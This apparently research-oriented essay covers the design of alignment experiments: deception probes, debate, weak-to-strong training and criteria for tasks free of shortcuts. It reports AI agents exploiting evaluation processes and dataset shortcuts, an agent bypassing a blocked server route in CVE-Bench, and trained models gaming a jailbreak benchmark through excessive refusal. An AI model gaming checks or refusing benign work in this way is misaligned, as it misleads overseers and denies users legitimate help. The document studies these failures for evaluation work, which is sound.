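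Agreement with people is reassuring, but it doesn't show what a judge responds to. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge and found a correlation of 0.84 between its scores and human raters' scores on 50 conversations. But when both marked which listed faults each conversation contained, their agreement was very low (F1 of 0.11). The judge and the raters often reached the same verdict for different reasons. If a model learned to avoid whatever the judge was reacting to, the judge and the raters might stop agreeing.

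### Do deception probes beat a reader of the text?

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers hope probes can detect lies that a reader would miss. The natural trivial baseline is a classifier given only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may just be relying on the wording.

Apollo Research's 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also showed GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though the researchers had spent more effort on improving the probes. The high scores therefore don't show that the probes detected anything beyond what can be read in the transcripts.

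The same year, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) proposed scoring a probe by how much a monitor with access to the model's internals outperforms one without that access. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule with simpler baselines. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe outperforms both a baseline that always guesses the most common label and a word-frequency classifier applied to the question.

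How much a probe improves on a simple word-based classifier varies a lot with what it is meant to detect. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect answers that flatter the user. A word-frequency classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that classifiers using word patterns alone scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreak attempts, since both have a distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, word patterns scored 0.83 and the model's internals 0.97, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe when both were trained on synthetic data and tested on new datasets.

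A probe that beats a word counter may still not be detecting lies, because another part of the context may reveal the label. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from models that were either acting as ordinary assistants or playing characters such as a flat-earther. Every false answer came with a character's instructions and every true one with the assistant's, so the instructions alone revealed the label. Several earlier probes had been trained on data with the same flaw. When the researchers removed it by putting true and false answers under the same character's instructions, many of the probes failed.

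Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests that each reverse the usual link between truth and another property. One test does this with following instructions. The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". A probe that detects disobedience will classify the correct answer as a lie. The other two tests use how likely the model was to give an answer and what its character privately believed. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. The team's new probe passed all three, though they had designed both the probe and the tests.

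*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a similar problem using a control that resembles a constant policy. The researchers inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes could still detect whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. Such a probe could score well on a standard deception test just by detecting the instruction.

The text reader also shouldn't see cues that give away the answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) removed the system prompt from the transcripts that GPT-5.5 Pro judged, so that the model couldn't simply read an instruction to lie.

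In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that probes can add something. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, balanced so that length and number of messages wouldn't reveal the label, and tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions. These margins are small, and the comparison leaves out some strong competitors, namely monitors that can see the agent's reasoning and Claude Opus 5.5, which refused too many of the requests to be included.

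Their other experiment is more convincing because a classifier that reads only the text can't do better than chance. Two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, but one was trained to have it and is lying. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts look the same. The probe, which hadn't been trained on this pair, reached 0.995, so it must have used something inside the models. It could still be responding to traces of the goal, which only the lying model has, rather than to the lie, but detecting those traces would also be useful to a monitor.

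### When capability raises a safety score

General capability can also raise a safety score. Petrova and Burden describe a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlate strongly with general capability. Developers can then present gains in general capability as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Some benchmarks are exceptions, such as MASK, where honesty doesn't correlate with general capability.

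Using a metric that defeats constant policies, such as balanced accuracy, doesn't remove the influence of general ability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that models' scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a model needs knowledge to recognize that an action is dangerous. But suppose a team trains a model to care more about safety, and the model improves on both R-Judge and exams. The team can't tell whether greater concern for safety or greater general ability raised the R-Judge score without a control model that gained the same general ability and had no safety training.

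Correlations across only a few models are also unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognizing benign records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

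## Case reports from oversight experiments

Researchers in *scalable oversight* study whether a weaker supervisor, human or model, can get correct work from a stronger model. People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, so these researchers want to know which supervision methods would still work. An experiment needs a task where the supervision makes a difference. If the supervisor can find the answer alone, or the strong model would have given it without supervision, a high score is no evidence that the method works.

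*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds on *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model could do better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with expert answers only at the end. The method under study has to beat two trivial heuristics: ignoring the model and accepting whatever it says.

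### Questions that skimming doesn't answer

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens, mostly science fiction stories. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that require an understanding of the whole text, so they tried each one on two groups of people:

1. Five timed readers saw the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer.
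2. Three to five untimed readers read the whole text, answered, and said whether the question was clear.

A question counted as hard if most timed readers got it wrong and most untimed readers got it right. About half the questions qualified, and the writers earned a bonus for each. When new readers without a time limit answered a sample of the hard questions, their majority vote was right 89.1 percent of the time, so the questions are hard to answer by skimming but usually fair.

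With timed readers, researchers don't have to guess in advance which clues a hurried person will use. But the filter only catches what people can exploit in 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues also trained models on the questions and options without the text. The best of these scored 43.3 percent overall and 38.2 percent on the hard questions, where chance is 25 percent. The same model with excerpts from the text scored 55.4 and 46.1 percent, so more than half of its advantage over chance didn't depend on the text. (Picking the option whose words appear most in the text, a more obvious heuristic, was right only 26.6 percent of the time.)

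Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer each question about a story, with help from a chatbot that had the text. Four participants averaged 48.6 percent alone and 76.8 percent with the chatbot, whose own best score was 66.9 percent. Participants with the chatbot therefore did better than either trivial heuristic, ignoring the chatbot or copying its answers, would have done.

A fifth participant, apparently a talented speed-reader, scored 89 percent without help. The researchers dropped this person's results because sandwiching assumes that participants need the model. With the speed-reader included, the unaided average would have been about 57 percent. The exclusion is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, it makes it harder to notice when the chatbot fails to help. Testing participants on separate questions beforehand would avoid excluding anyone after seeing their results.

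### Debate and its baselines

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Several debate studies use stories from QuALITY and don't let the judge read them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain that a judge that knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Fiction helps because a judge is unlikely to know the plot.

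Another reason they avoided datasets such as MMLU was that a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede. A judge could then score well by picking whichever side hadn't given up. That shortcut wouldn't help on a question where neither debater knew the answer, which is where people would most need the method. QuALITY's long stories and plausible wrong options give the dishonest debater something to argue with.

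In their experiment, the debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and it is the wrong answer half the time. They also included a no-help baseline, in which the judge saw only the question and two possible answers:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
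|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% (estimate) |

People scored 88 percent with debate and 60 percent without any help, so debate seems to have helped them by about 28 points. Comparing their score with the 50 percent expected by chance would overstate the gain as 38 points. The 28-point estimate is approximate because the human no-help baseline used 24 questions that weren't among the 47 in the main test, but a difference in the questions is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

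The model judge's score of 48 percent also suggests that it couldn't answer from memory. The stories are in the public domain and probably in many models' training data, so researchers should repeat the baseline whenever they change the judge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters and found that judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. To check that judges needed the debate, the researchers asked for their probabilities beforehand, which were between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. This takes less work than running a separate baseline, but people can feel unsure and still guess right more often than chance, so it's safer to measure their accuracy without the debate. Dishonest debaters also often took longer to write, which could have given them away, so the judge saw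 neither side's latest speech until both were in.

A no-help baseline shows whether a debate helps as a whole, but not which part of it helps. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds with the story. They were more accurate when they saw passages that human writers had selected to support each answer, but the writers' arguments did not improve their accuracy. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the passages alone and 72 to 73 percent of the time when they also saw arguments, which is not a significant difference.

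Khan and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of their debates. The model judge did best with the quotes alone, less well with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Much of debate's benefit on QuALITY may therefore come from showing the judge relevant pieces of the story. Competition between the debaters could still help, since it gave each side a reason to find quotes that the other would leave out.

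In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. On math, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone.

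If the researchers had used only consultancy as a baseline, debate would have looked successful everywhere. Consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Hiding the story ensures the judge needs help, but it tests only whether debate can supply missing information. Someone supervising a more capable AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

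### Weak-to-strong training

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarizes the procedure in three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels and measure its performance.
2. Have the teacher label new data, and train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling.

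The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is 60 percent accurate, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 65 percent. The student has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25.

A student that copies all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0. But a student that ignores the teacher can still score well. If some pattern in the data lets it reach 75 percent without the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.75.

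Khan and colleagues calculated a PGR of about 0.6 for debate, but they used the judge's unaided accuracy as the zero point, so a judge who ignores the debate scores 0. Researchers who use the original formula need to report separately how well the student does without a teacher.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of raising PGR. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Depending on the kind of data, the student had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, or whether a math solution or a piece of code was correct.

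Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. In the example above, these PGRs would correspond to accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 percent.

The agents found methods that worked much better on this data. The numbers don't show that the agents are four times as good at research as the people, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues point out that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from selecting methods that happened to work on those items.

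### Shortcuts that survived the precautions

Wen and colleagues tried hard to make the data resistant to shortcuts. They made sure that models couldn't solve the tasks just by remembering training data. For the coding task, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't predict the label from difficulty alone. They also collected solutions from several language models to reduce the influence of any one model's style.

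The agents found shortcuts anyway. On math, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right. Balancing the labels doesn't prevent this. For example, three of six solutions to a problem might be correct and give the answer 12, while the other three are wrong and give 10, 14 and 15. Accepting the most common answer and rejecting the others then classifies all six correctly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes an agent that used this rule and skipped the teacher.

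Voting on an answer is a shortcut here because the experiment is about what a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. It is otherwise a sensible way to solve math problems, and it might be enough for someone who only wants correct labels.

On code, the agents learned to group solutions by the model that wrote them, then found which groups contained more correct ones. Using solutions from several models, as a precaution against one model's style, probably made this possible, since authorship can't predict correctness when every solution has the same author. Suppose one model wrote 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct, and another wrote 100, of which 30 are correct. The labels are balanced overall, but accepting everything by the first model and rejecting everything by the second is right 70 percent of the time. If the teacher is at 60 percent and the ceiling at 80, that rule has a PGR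 of 0.5. Balancing the labels within each model's solutions would remove this shortcut.

The tests from earlier sections could easily have missed both patterns. The math shortcut requires comparing several solutions to the same problem, so a partial-input baseline that reads one solution at a time can't find it. A classifier could learn to recognize authors from single solutions, but someone would first have to train it on the labels.

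The agents also found several ways to exploit the evaluation process, and the team disqualified the entries it caught. No one on the team had predicted the exploits or the dataset shortcuts. When the team patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

Wen and colleagues therefore let the agents develop methods only on chat preferences, which had proved harder to exploit, and held out math and code to test whether the methods transferred. This seems the right decision, because a rule about the most frequent math answer can't influence a method that agents develop on chat replies.

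Chat preferences may still have shortcuts that nobody has found. OpenAI's summarization studies showed that human labelers often favor longer answers, so a sensible check would be to train a classifier on only the length of each reply.

### What transferred and what did not

The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to math and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

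These results are good evidence that the best idea isn't just a trick for chat data, but they aren't conclusive. The math and code data still contained the known shortcuts, and a student can learn a pattern such as an author's style during training even if the method's designer didn't intend it.

The study also tested ideas out of distribution, on competition problems for math and harder problems for code. Some ideas that exploited patterns in the math and coding datasets passed these tests too, probably because the researchers collected solutions to the new problems in the same way. Correct answers to a competition problem still agree with each other, and a better model still writes more of the correct code.

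Moving the coin in CoinRun separated the shortcut from the goal. In a coding task, one shortcut is to judge a solution by which model wrote it, and making the problems harder doesn't remove that shortcut because a solution's author still predicts whether it is correct. To test for it, an experimenter needs solutions from new models, or equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each of the original models.

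Wen and colleagues suggest letting agents work on several datasets at once, then testing their ideas on new ones. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to safety benchmarks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The team also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The method estimates how reliable each teacher label is, combines the label with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the result. It improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

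The technical post identifies the method tested at that scale as a different idea from the 0.97 method, with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. Some accounts make the result sound like a failure of the 0.97 method. Anthropic's summary says the researchers tested the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does at that scale.

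The result shows that a high PGR on two small models isn't enough reason to expect a gain in production, but it leaves open whether the agents' idea was a shortcut and whether it can work on large models. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels, probably because the preferences were elicited crudely, as a single choice between A and B. They tried only one idea and one way of eliciting preferences, so the cause is still uncertain.

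### Using agents to search for shortcuts

Because the agents tend to find shortcuts, a team could use them to test a task before an experiment begins. The team would give them a draft of the task without the weak teacher's labels and ask for the best score they can get. This would be a no-help baseline for weak-to-strong training, and the agents might find patterns that a single trained model would miss. The team could then read the successful methods and fix the task.

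There is a good case for trying this, because the agents found patterns that the datasets' builders had missed, and many such patterns are easy to check once someone has pointed them out. The price is also reasonable. At the study's rate of about $22 per agent-hour, a 50-hour search would cost about $1,100, though experiments with larger models would cost more.

Someone would still have to decide which successes are shortcuts. An agent without the teacher's labels might score well because it found a flaw in the data or because it drew out knowledge the strong model already had. Wen and colleagues count the second as a legitimate solution. They say they could still understand the agents' ideas and could check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, but they expect this to get harder if agents optimize only for the score.

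An agent may also find shortcuts that don't matter for the planned experiment. A student that reads one math solution at a time can't tell which answer is most common, so the most-frequent-answer rule matters only if the person or agent designing the method can use it. The team should check whether anything in its training setup could exploit each shortcut the search finds. It should also confirm each pattern on new items, since a long search with repeated scoring will turn up some coincidences.

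If agents search a task for shortcuts and find none, that would be weak evidence that it has none. The April study wasn't designed to measure what share of a dataset's shortcuts agents find, and nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers could estimate this share by planting several known shortcuts of different kinds in a dataset and counting how many the agents report. If the agents found nine out of ten, finding none in the real task would be fairly reassuring, at least about shortcuts of those kinds.

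## Criteria for choosing a task

Having agents search for shortcuts costs money, so a team should start with the cheaper checks. The eight criteria below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Their numerical limits are judgment calls, and a team that wants different limits should set them before seeing any results.

1. **Write down the objective and its rivals.** The team states in one sentence what the model should learn, then lists simple rules that might earn the score without it. Someone who didn't design the task should add to the list. The task passes if, for every rule, the team can describe an input where the rule and the objective give different answers. Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line task would have failed, because nothing in the training separated "reach lines" from "reach yellow things". In Bean and colleagues' review, 78 percent of articles defined what their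 benchmark measured, but for nearly half of those there is no agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one example. In such cases they suggest stating what the ability is not, for instance that repeating a memorized answer isn't reasoning. A list of rival heuristics does the same job.

2. **Run trivial baselines.** These include every constant answer, copying part of the input, picking the longest option, and partial-input baselines. For agents, the team should add doing nothing and returning everything. Zhu and colleagues found that on τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent could pass a further 2 percent, on top of the 38 percent it gets for doing nothing, by dumping the whole database into its reply. For research agents, a natural baseline is to tune the settings of an existing method, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does. The task passes if no baseline beats the best constant guess by more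 than about 10 points. With 200 two-choice items, luck alone can move a score by 7 points, so a much stricter limit needs a larger sample. SNLI would fail by a wide margin, since a word-counting classifier that never saw the premise beat the most common label by 33 points.

3. **Show the graders heuristic outputs.** The team makes outputs that follow a heuristic and clearly miss the objective, such as a copied opening that leaves out an article's main point. It pairs each with a good output and mixes the pairs into the graders' normal work. The task passes if graders pick the good output at least 90 percent of the time. The team should repeat this during training with outputs in the current model's style, so that graders can't recognize the test pairs. OpenAI's 2019 labelers, who preferred copied openings to human-written summaries, show why the test is necessary. Model graders also need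 blank replies. On WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, Zhu and colleagues found that a language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A".

4. **Calculate what constant policies earn.** This takes only the metric and the share of each label. The task passes if every constant policy gets the same low score. Balanced accuracy meets this condition and F1 doesn't, as Wang and colleagues showed with the policy of always answering "unsafe". A test made up only of harmful requests needs benign ones too.

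5. **Measure the headroom.** The team needs a measured ceiling, from careful experts or a program that is known to solve the tasks, because 100 percent may be out of reach. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section. The task passes if at least half of the range between chance and the ceiling lies above the best heuristic, and the team can afford enough items to detect the gain it expects. By this measure, TL;DR was a better choice than CNN/Daily Mail for OpenAI's summarizers, at least against the length heuristic.

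6. **Include cases that separate each heuristic from the objective.** The team also needs matched cases where the two agree. The task passes if the heuristic fails nearly all the separating cases while careful people do about as well on them as on the matched ones. Thirty cases per heuristic are often enough, because a model that follows the objective might get 25 right and one that follows the heuristic might get 3. BERT's scores on MultiNLI and HANS differed about that much.

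7. **Let agents look for a cheap route.** The team runs the kind of agent search suggested by the weak-to-strong study, with a fixed budget, and repeats it after each fix. The task passes if nothing the agents find clearly beats the best known heuristic on new items.

8. **Find a second task without the same artifacts.** It should share the objective but have different sources, writers and format, and preferably a different grader. The task passes if the best heuristics from the first task score near chance on the second. The team then relies only on results that hold on both. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents speed up software, similarly recommends counting a speedup only if it survives changed workloads or validation data.

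Ordinary pilot runs can find some of the shortcuts that an agent search would. *Automating ML for Science* used pilot runs to find shortcuts and closed them before the main experiment. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, agents kept passing one kind of attack that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server. They could pass by contacting the server themselves. Once the developers blocked this, success rates fell by 10 percent.

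*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading of such runs. A language model reads the record of a finished run and checks whether the setup offered an unintended way to score, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A suspicious action alone is not enough, since an agent may open an answer file and not use it.

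*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows the need for a second task. In one experiment, agents developed training methods to protect a model from prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the data it processes. One method, tuned on a single benchmark, closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score there. It closed only 2.0 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent). The weak-to-strong study showed that a harder test set from the same source isn't enough.

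### Calculating the headroom

The headroom above the heuristic is

headroom = (ceiling − best heuristic) / (ceiling − chance)

In two hypothetical tasks, a model reads an article and two summaries and picks the more faithful summary. Task A uses ordinary news articles, and Task B uses articles whose main point comes late. The best heuristic on both tasks is to pick the summary that shares more words with the article's opening.

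| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| Best heuristic | 78% | 56% |
| Ceiling (careful people) | 92% | 85% |
| Headroom | 14/42 = 33% | 29/35 = 83% |
| Score of a method that gains half the range above the heuristic | 85% | 70.5% |
| Items needed per arm | about 479 | about 170 |

The last row is the number of items needed to tell the method from the heuristic, with one set of items for each:

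n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the heuristic's score and p₂ is the method's. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.2991 / 0.0049, or about 479, for Task A and 7.85 × 0.4544 / 0.02103, or about 170, for Task B.

Task A would already have failed the test with trivial baselines, and using it anyway would take 2.8 times as many items, even though people find it easier. A paired test, in which both systems answer the same items, needs fewer items if the systems tend to get the same ones right. The formula leaves out differences between training runs, so extra items can't make up for having trained only one model.

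A task should have a wide range between chance and the ceiling as well as high headroom. Suppose chance is 50 percent, the heuristic scores 51 percent and the ceiling is 53 percent. The headroom is 67 percent, but a method that gained half of the remaining range would score only one point above the heuristic, and detecting that difference would take about 39,000 items per arm.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on its inputs. If Task A's ceiling comes from 100 human answers, its margin of error is about 5 points, and the headroom could be from 24 to 40 percent. If someone later finds a better heuristic, the headroom will be lower than the team thought.

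### How published rules compare

Chen and colleagues' rules are the most detailed ones written for alignment experiments of this kind. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure had its own set of benchmarks, and each benchmark had to meet these conditions:

- **Baseline.** The untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9. Above 0.9 there is little left to improve, and below 0.05 the model may lack an ability that alignment training can't supply.
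- **Size.** There are at least 25 scorable samples, and variations on one scenario count once. The benchmarks they chose averaged about 200 test examples.
- **Inspection.** Researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They check that the labels are right and that the responses show the failure itself, not confusion about the setup. The benchmark must also differ from the others in its set and run in about 30 minutes.

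A method's result on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its overall result for a failure is the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for that failure, so it can't win by exploiting a single benchmark. If a method closes 60, 60 and 10 percent of the gap, the ordinary average is 43 percent and the geometric mean is 33. If the last figure is 0, the ordinary average is still 40, but the geometric mean is 0.

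Another benchmark, which the agents never see, has to test the same mechanism on a different distribution. For example, Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a benchmark for one can't show whether a fix for the other generalizes.

These rules are sensible, but none requires measuring how well a heuristic scores. The limits of 0.05 and 0.9 apply to the untrained model's score. Suppose that model scores 60 percent on the invented Task A, which is within the limits. A method that taught it only to pick the summary closest to the opening would raise its score to 78 percent and close 45 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

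Chen and colleagues ran into a trivial heuristic when their agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Refusing more often raised the score, although the agents' instructions stated that refusing, hedging or always rejecting could not. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for refusing benign requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 percent of benign requests. A geometric mean wouldn't prevent this, because a model that refuses everything does well on every jailbreak benchmark in the set.

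Larger experiments that targeted ten failures at once included checks for excessive refusal and for incoherent text, which a judge would otherwise rate as harmless. On a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed the refusal check. The highest-scoring rejected version scored 48.0, while the best accepted version scored 21.6. The checks evidently work, but they aren't among the rules for admitting a benchmark, so a team that copied only those rules would miss them.

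The other conditions are also fairly easy to meet. A fault that affects 5 percent of examples has a 28 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 25, and patterns across a whole dataset can be invisible in single examples. With 25 items per arm, the smallest detectable gain over Task B's heuristic is 33 points by the formula above, but only 29 points are available. With 200 items, a gain of about 13 points could be detected.

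The unseen benchmark sometimes came from the same source as the ones the agents trained against. For power seeking, it was a set of new games from the same benchmark, and for privacy, it was a different regulation. Such a test has new scenarios but may share the artifacts of the old ones. Chen and colleagues partly compensated for this with Petri, an auditing tool that generates its own scenarios. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the accepted methods may also have harmed capabilities that nobody measured.

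Other published rules cover some of these gaps:

| Criterion | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and rivals | Objective only | Objective only | Objective and what it excludes |
| Trivial baselines | No | Reported, with no limit set | Only for side skills such as formatting |
| Graders | Sample of responses read by hand | Judges tested for accuracy and resistance to gaming | Automated reading of answers checked |
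| Constant policies | Not in the admission rules | Guesses and trivial changes should fail | No |
| Headroom | Limits on the untrained model's score | A solver shows that the tasks are possible | No |
| Separating cases | No | No | Reworded items |
| Search for cheap routes | Agents monitored for cheating | Odd pilot results inspected | Errors analyzed afterward |
| Second task | Yes | No | Comparison with similar benchmarks |

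*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) proposes a shorter list for agents that use tools: tasks should be correct and automatically checkable (validity), require varied sequences of tools (coverage), and be hard enough to separate stronger agents from weaker ones (difficulty). A set of tasks could meet all three conditions and still reward a shortcut.

The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Bean and colleagues want a score to represent an ability, and Zhu and colleagues want a recorded success to mean that the agent actually completed the task. An alignment experimenter also needs to know which of several rules produced the behavior, and only the separating cases test that directly.

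### Where the criteria conflict

Realistic tasks tend to offer more shortcuts because, as Shao and colleagues point out, each step toward realism adds new ones. A model can memorize the answers to a fixed test, steer a simulated user, find the grader's files in a realistic computer environment, or use live feedback to work out the answer. They audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00. Those comparisons cover only known shortcuts, so they don't show how inflated a typical score is.

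Results on clean tasks, by contrast, may not carry over to real use. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Real material can be unrepresentative too. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they don't show how a model would handle larger numbers.

A team that can run two tasks can use the clean one to find out what the model learned and the realistic one to find out whether the gain carries over. If it can run only one and wants to know what training taught the model, it should choose the clean one. A good score on a realistic task that the model can solve with a shortcut wouldn't answer either question.

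Selecting items to rule out trivial heuristics also makes the task less typical. Suppose the main point comes late in 8 percent of news articles, and a method improves a summarizer by 20 points on those and not at all on the rest. The average gain across ordinary news is 1.6 points. An experiment on only the selected articles may still show that the method taught the model to find the main point, but it would greatly overstate the practical benefit. The team should therefore report what share of the candidate items it kept and how the model does on the others. Removing items that a model solves easily also discards some that test the objective properly.

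A team that tries many drafts of a task on one model and keeps the one with the most headroom could also be misled by overfitting. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent was given the results of six models on 107 computer-use tasks and looked for ways to pick 32 tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00 because the agent had fitted its selection to the first six. The team should therefore measure the headroom of its chosen draft again with new items and a different model.

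A cleaner task needs fewer items, and the savings can pay for some of the work of making it. If each item costs $5 to write and label, two separate arms would cost $4,790 on the invented Task A and $1,700 on the cleaner Task B, a saving of $3,090. A team on a tight budget can still write the list of rivals, calculate the scores of constant policies and run the trivial baselines. The agent search matters most when agents or reinforcement learning will optimize hard against the score, so a team that only prompts a model can postpone it.

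Some experiments need a planted shortcut, and *BAITBENCH* shows how to build such a task. In one of its tasks, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user. The number to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the row's features, a fixed offset for the entity, and noise. The public test contains entities from the training data, so an agent can look up their offsets. The hidden test contains only new entities, whose offsets the agent cannot look up, so it has to use the features.

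The gap between the public and hidden scores then shows whether an agent's gain was real. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap was 1.005 for runs that the judges called reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. (The judges had seen the hidden scores, so some of this agreement is built in.)

For this kind of experiment, the planted shortcut should beat chance on the public test and the other trivial baselines should not. The hidden test should meet the usual criteria. An honest approach should earn a reasonable score, or the experiment can't show whether a model preferred the shortcut or had no alternative. The rate of cheating depends heavily on which shortcut the experimenters plant. Judges found reward hacking in 82.5 percent of runs on the task with entities, but in only 16.3 percent on a task where the labels were coin flips and the honest result was no better than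 chance. A remedy that works against one planted shortcut therefore needs testing on others.

### When no task passes

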